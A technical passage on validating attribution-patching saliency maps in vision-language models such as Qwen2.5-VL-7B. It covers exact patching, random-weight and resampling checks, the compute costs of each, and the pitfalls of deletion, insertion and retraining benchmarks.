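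EAGLE uses less memory because it needs no backward pass, but it runs the model many times. Chen and colleagues give the number of runs for n regions as ½n² + ½n, which is 2,080 for 64 regions and 840,456 for 1,296 separate visual tokens. The search is therefore practical only if tokens are grouped into fairly large regions, and when one region covers both the bus and the road, we can't tell which of them the model used.

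## Which checks should be run, and what do they cost?

Scoring the residual vector of every visual token at every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B takes three passes with AtP and 36,288 with exact patching. About 1,100 passes are enough to check an AtP map for the main faults of saliency maps.

For example, in the earlier question about the color of the bus, the base image shows the red bus and the source image is an edited copy with a blue bus. Both are 1,008×1,008 pixels. We score 100 such pairs with AtP and run the more compute-intensive checks on ten of them.

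The patching code needs testing first, because a patch that never took effect looks like a component that doesn't matter. Bhutani and colleagues check that the source and base activations have the same shape and that the overwriting code runs. They also confirm that restoring all the clean activations brings back the clean answer, and that setting each patched location to zero changes at least one answer. In the bus example, replacing every visual token at the decoder's input must reproduce the source run's M, since the question is the same in both runs.

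Rounding can also hide small effects. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that Bhutani and colleagues used for most of their models, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. A logit in that range can't show an effect much smaller than 0.125, so it is safer to measure exact effects in 32-bit precision, as Zhang and colleagues did.

The table lists six checks, with the number of passes for one image pair unless it says otherwise.

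| Check | Statistic | Passes | What a failure means | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patches of 256 high-scored and 256 low-scored token-layer pairs | Error of the high scores; number of low-scored pairs with a large effect | 512 | AtP is inaccurate or misses tokens | About 1.2% of the low-scored pairs could still matter |
| Random weights in the decoder, merger or encoder, 20 copies of each | Signed and absolute rank correlation with the trained map, allowing for ‖δ‖ | 180 | The map may only show where the images differ | Noisy scores would change too |
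| An image pair with the same answer, and an unrelated question | Score relative to ‖δ‖ | 67 | Scores follow visible differences, or irrelevant objects affect M | What the model learned from its training data |
| A second source image | Rank correlation between the two maps | 65 | The result depends on the source image | Faults that both sources share |
| Resampled image pairs | 95% interval for a region's average score | 300 for all 100 pairs | There are too few pairs, or the effect varies | Errors that recur on every pair |
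| Top 16 tokens replaced together, against 250 random sets | Rank p-value | 252 | The ranking is no better than chance | Whether each score is right, or a smaller set would do |

Exact patching, resampling and joint replacement are standard in patching studies. The random-weight check adapts a saliency test to a multimodal model. Comparing AtP maps across source images extends comparisons researchers have made with exact patching. The same-answer pair is only analogous to label randomization.

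Including 30 passes for preliminary tests, the checks take about 1,100 passes per image pair, or two minutes at the ten forward passes a second assumed earlier. Checking ten pairs takes 20 minutes, while patching all their residual vectors exactly would take ten hours. The checks save much less time on small images. With 132 visual tokens, patching every residual vector exactly takes only about three times as many passes as the checks and has no approximation error.

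### Exact patches of high and low scores

Verifying the highest scores, as Kramár and colleagues do, catches those that are too high. To find scores that are too low, we also have to patch tokens with low AtP scores. We therefore patch the 256 highest-scored token-layer pairs (each is one visual token's residual vector at one layer) and another 256 drawn at random from the rest. Each set is 0.7% of all pairs.

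The threshold for a large effect should be fixed in advance, for example at 5% of the difference in M between the two runs. Suppose none of the 256 random pairs exceeds it. If a share p of all low-scored pairs did, the chance of missing every one of them would be (1 − p)²⁵⁶. This chance is 5% when p is about 1.2%, which gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

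Nearly all of the 36,288 pairs have low scores, so even if none of the 256 pairs checked exceeds the threshold, roughly 425 low-scoring pairs still could. That is enough for 15 visual tokens to matter at all 28 layers. If one of the 256 does exceed it, the upper limit rises to about 670 pairs.

More sampling lowers the limit on missed pairs only slowly. Reducing it to ten takes about 9,400 patches, and ruling out even one missed pair takes 95% of the exhaustive search. Sampling can show that AtP doesn't miss large numbers of important tokens, but not that it has found the only token that matters.

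Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, gives limits of this kind for exact patches in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. None of 44 patches at a given layer and position produced the answer that counted as a success, so the upper limit on the success rate was 8.0% with Zhang's two-sided interval, or 6.6% with the one-sided formula above. These 44 patches can't rule out a rate of 5%, although Zhang describes the result as far below a 5% decision threshold. Ruling it out with Zhang's interval would take 72 patches without a success. Zhang also patched individual heads 12,600 times without a success, but these patches reuse the same pictures, so they aren't independent trials.

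Including late layers can make a random sample look better than it is. Bhutani and colleagues replaced all the image tokens together at different layers and found that the patch loses most of its effect beyond a layer that varies by model. Doing this at all 28 layers takes 28 passes. If, for example, the joint patch stops working after layer 16, single tokens in later layers are unlikely to matter, and including them only adds easy cases. Excluding them leaves 20,736 pairs, and the same 256 patches limit the number missed to about 243.

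We can also patch whole blocks of tokens. If we divide the 36×36 grid of visual tokens into 6×6 squares, patching every square at every layer takes 1,008 passes. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching in blocks for a single prompt pair when a long input and many layers make it too slow to patch each token separately. Patching in blocks can also reveal redundant tokens, though opposite effects within a square may cancel.

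If the check fails because the high scores are in the right order but have the wrong size, exact patches of the top tokens may be enough. If it fails because low-scored tokens turn out to matter, we need a better estimate, such as AtP-IG or Guided-AP, or a search by blocks. The reliability score from Zhang and Wang can help us choose which components to patch first.

### Random weights

To test the decoder, we replace its weights with random ones, leave the encoder and merger trained, and compute the AtP map again. We then do the same for the merger alone and for the encoder alone. Shuffling the trained values within each weight matrix is a simple way to get random weights with realistic magnitudes. With 20 randomized copies of each of the three parts and three passes per copy, this takes 180 passes.

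We then compare each map with the trained model's map by Spearman correlation, once with signed values and once with absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found that these two comparisons can disagree completely. We also make a map of ‖δ‖, which needs no extra passes.

If both AtP maps resemble the ‖δ‖ map, they will also resemble each other. A partial correlation removes this shared part:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

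Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the trained and the random map, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with ‖δ‖. If r₁₂ is 0.60, r₁₃ is 0.80 and r₂₃ is 0.75, the partial correlation is zero, so the lengths of the patch directions account for all the similarity between the maps.

A quick version of this check needs no forward or backward passes. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one fixed input by two unrelated random vectors to see how much of the result came from the input, and concluded that the input's structure dominates the product. If we multiply δ by random vectors in the same way and the resulting map outlines the bus, the outline in the AtP map is not evidence of anything the model learned.

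Randomizing the decoder is a better test of a claim about how the decoder uses the picture than randomizing the merger or the encoder. Randomizing either of those gives the trained decoder vectors unlike any from its training, and the map may change for that reason alone. If the random decoder's absolute map stays the same even after we allow for ‖δ‖, exact patches on the random copy will show whether the real effects stayed the same too.

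### Pairs with the same answer

Label randomization would require retraining Qwen2.5-VL on shuffled answers until it had memorized them, which is impractical. As a stand-in, we can use image pairs that differ in content but share the same answer. For example, we can edit the photograph of the red bus to turn the white car beside it green. The patch direction then has a large norm at the car's tokens, but the right answer is still "red".

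We then compare the sizes of the scores relative to ‖δ‖. Suppose ‖δ‖ is 40 at a typical bus token in the original pair and at a typical car token in the new one. If the AtP scores are 0.20 and 0.02 in size, the model's output is ten times as sensitive to the change in the bus. If both are 0.20, the map mostly shows what changed in the picture. In that case, either AtP is wrong about the car or the model confuses the car's color with the bus's. We can find out which by patching some of the car tokens exactly.

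The new pair has the same base run and the same M, so the gradient is already available and the AtP map takes only one more forward pass. We can also keep the original pair and ask an unrelated question, such as the earlier one about the weather. If the picture comes before the question, the wording can't affect the visual tokens, so δ is identical for both questions and only the gradient changes. This is closer to label randomization, which also keeps the pictures and changes the answers. It takes two passes, and 64 exact patches bring the total to 67.

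Both tests use the trained weights, so neither can show what the model would have done with different training.

Patching between two runs that give the same answer is a poor way to show that a component has no causal role. In Zhang's experiment, the base run uses a question that the model got wrong, and the source run uses one that it got right and that has a different right answer. On a yes/no benchmark such as POPE, where the questions are about whether an object is in a picture, the model therefore gives the same answer in both runs. If the right answer in the base run is "yes", the model wrongly answered "no" there and correctly answered "no" in the source run. Patching between them would rarely produce a "yes", even at a position that controls the answer. The lack of successful patches is therefore weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that the middle layers encode the right answer but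 that it has no effect on the output.

### Other sources and other image pairs

A second source image takes one more forward pass, plus 64 exact patches of the top tokens. If it is another blue-bus version of the photograph, made with a different editing program, its map should agree with the first. If it is a gray picture, its map measures something different, so some disagreement is legitimate. Dividing each map's effects by the total difference in M between its two runs, as *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* does, puts both maps on the same scale.

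Bhutani and colleagues found some agreement between different sources of replacement tokens. In each model, they looked for the layer after which replacing the image tokens with those from a gray picture leaves most answers intact. They then used this layer to predict where restoring clean tokens would stop repairing answers about a degraded picture. Across seven models, the average error was 1.53 layers, compared with 3.65 when they assumed the same relative depth for every model. But they replaced all the image tokens together, so they didn't test whether maps of individual tokens agree.

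To get intervals, we add up the signed scores over the bus in each of the 100 image pairs. We then draw 100 pairs with replacement, average their totals, and repeat this 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages. The resampling needs no passes beyond the 300 that AtP used for scoring. If the interval includes zero, we can't tell whether the region raises or lowers M on average.

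Resampling has to be done by image, not by question. One benchmark that Bhutani and colleagues used has 591 questions about 149 images, or about four per image. If the scores for each image's questions were perfectly correlated, treating them as independent would make the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be. Bhutani and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole images.

Stable results can still depend on the study's design. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they gave to a chosen part of an image. Two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. But when the researchers measured attention from different positions, such as the words of the question instead of the last token, a median of only 49 heads stayed in the top 100. A resampling interval doesn't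 include this uncertainty, so the analysis is worth repeating with another reasonable metric or wording.

### Replacing the top tokens together

Replacing a single redundant token can have little effect, so we also replace the 16 highest-scored tokens at one layer together. We compare the change in M with the changes from replacing random sets of 16 tokens. We should fix the number of tokens and the layer in advance or choose them on other image pairs. Otherwise, the best of many attempts will look better than it is.

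Kadir and Sonntag turn the rank of the chosen set into a p-value with the same formula as in the earlier test against random networks. With 250 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004. Testing more hypotheses requires more random sets. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, so the minimum of 0.004 rose to 0.048 after correction. If we tested all 28 layers, we would need at least 559 random sets for any layer to be significant at the 5% level.

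Comparing the chosen heads with a single random set is not enough. In one experiment, Kadir and Sonntag forced a set of heads to attend either to the part of the picture with the right answer or to another part, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. This difference ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 for random sets of heads from the same layers, but only from −0.30 to 0.17 for sets chosen by their attention. A chosen set could have looked excellent or useless depending on which random set it was compared with, and none was significantly better than its random sets. Two earlier papers they discuss each used only one random set.

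The same controls supported a different claim. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped heads from attending to the image, two of the chosen sets of heads reduced the probability of the right answer far more than any of 250 random sets did. Their reductions were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average.

Random sets of visual tokens drawn from the whole picture are easy to beat because most contain mainly background. It is fairer to match the random tokens to the chosen ones by ‖δ‖, or to move a set of the same shape to another part of the picture. Ranking tokens by ‖δ‖ alone is another useful baseline. Bhutani and colleagues include it among their controls, along with rankings by gradient norm and clean activation norm.

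They also patched seven different numbers of tokens, from 1 to 256. In Gemma 4 12B, the model without an encoder, they had to patch 22.2 tokens in AtP order, or 53.1 in random order, to recover half as many answers as a full replacement did. This was at the first layer where patching could repair answers. The advantage of AtP order was much smaller than in the models with an encoder. Testing the AtP order and ten random orders at seven sizes takes 77 passes, but ten random orders can't give a p-value below 0.09.

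To rule out tokens that affect almost any answer, such as attention sinks, we can make the same replacement while asking the unrelated question.

We can also patch in the other direction by putting the top tokens' base-run activations into the source run. But some tests that look different are the same. Replacing the top tokens in the base run creates exactly the same network state as starting from the source run and restoring everything except those tokens at the same layer. Bhutani and colleagues point this out for image and text positions. The two results therefore don't count as separate evidence.

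### Why deletion and insertion curves can mislead

The earlier tests remove or reveal the highest-scored parts of a picture. Researchers often plot the results as deletion and insertion curves, which show the probability of the original answer at each step. A good map gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

The deletion and insertion tests barely separate good maps from bad ones when the model can answer from the text alone. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 with the picture and 0.90 without it. If the curves stay between these values, as they normally would, every map gets an area between 0.90 and 0.95. A perfect map and a random one can then differ by at most 0.05. All the maps score badly on deletion and well on insertion.

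In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) asked a model "Is there a tennis racket?" and removed the area inside a hand-drawn box around the racket. The probability hardly changed, and they concluded that the test penalizes a perfect explanation. But the box shows where a person would look. If the model doesn't need the racket to answer, a map that marks it as necessary is wrong, and the flat curve is right. The test's weakness is instead that it can't rank maps on such questions.

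They also ranked explanation methods separately by how well they ordered image patches and how well they ordered words. The two rankings had almost no correlation (Kendall correlation of −0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1). This suggests that deletion and insertion scores don't measure a general quality of the method. But a method could also be good at ordering image patches and bad at ordering words, and the comparison covers only nine methods, including a random one.

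Their alternative removes the top-scored parts of the picture and the text, separately and together:

synergy = p(both removed) − p(picture parts removed) − p(text parts removed) + p(nothing removed)

It is positive when the model needs both kinds of evidence and negative when either is enough:

| Probability of the answer | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 |
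| Picture evidence removed | 0 | 1 |
| Text evidence removed | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| *Synergy* | 1 | −1 |

When the picture and the text are fully redundant, a map scores lower the earlier it ranks the evidence, and an uninformative map does better. The metric therefore doesn't solve the redundancy problem that motivated it. It is better suited to questions that require both the picture and the text, and Ky and colleagues chose datasets designed to limit answers from text alone.

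The metric averages synergy over K removal steps and K reveal steps, which takes 6K + 2 forward passes, or 62 for ten steps. On three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average was 0.089 for IG, 0.073 for random maps and 0.102 for the best method, which is based on LRP. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across questions, which was at least 0.10 for every method.

With AtP, we can detect the problem before computing any scores by comparing M in the base and source runs. If changing the red bus to a blue one barely changes M, the picture has little influence on this answer, and we should leave the pair out or count it separately. When the outcome is a share of correct answers, we can subtract the share that stays correct without the picture, as Bhutani and colleagues do in their test with gray pictures. If 40% of answers stay correct when the gray picture replaces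 the original from the start, and 70% stay correct when the replacement happens at a later layer, then (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 50%, of the image-dependent answers stay correct after the later replacement.

### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) addresses the other problem with deletion, which is that the altered pictures are unlike the training data. Its benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels that a saliency map scores highest with an average color, in both the training and the test pictures, then trains a new classifier on the altered pictures. If accuracy falls more than it does after removing random pixels, the highest-scored pixels contain information that classifiers need.

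Retraining made a large difference. Even with 90% of the pixels removed at random, new classifiers reached about 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% on the original photographs. Plain gradients, IG and guided backpropagation were no better than random selection at finding the important pixels. Some methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

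ROAR requires training a new classifier for every map and every fraction of pixels removed. That is feasible for an image classifier, but training Qwen2.5-VL takes trillions of tokens. Briefly fine-tuning the model on altered pictures would take much less compute, but it would still change the weights we want to explain.

Retraining also means that ROAR tests a different model from the one the map describes. Suppose the original model uses the roof of a bus to identify its color, and the map correctly highlights the roof. If we remove the roof from every picture and retrain, the new model can learn to use the doors and lose no accuracy. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for some model to learn the task, while AtP estimates the effect of replacing one activation in a particular model.
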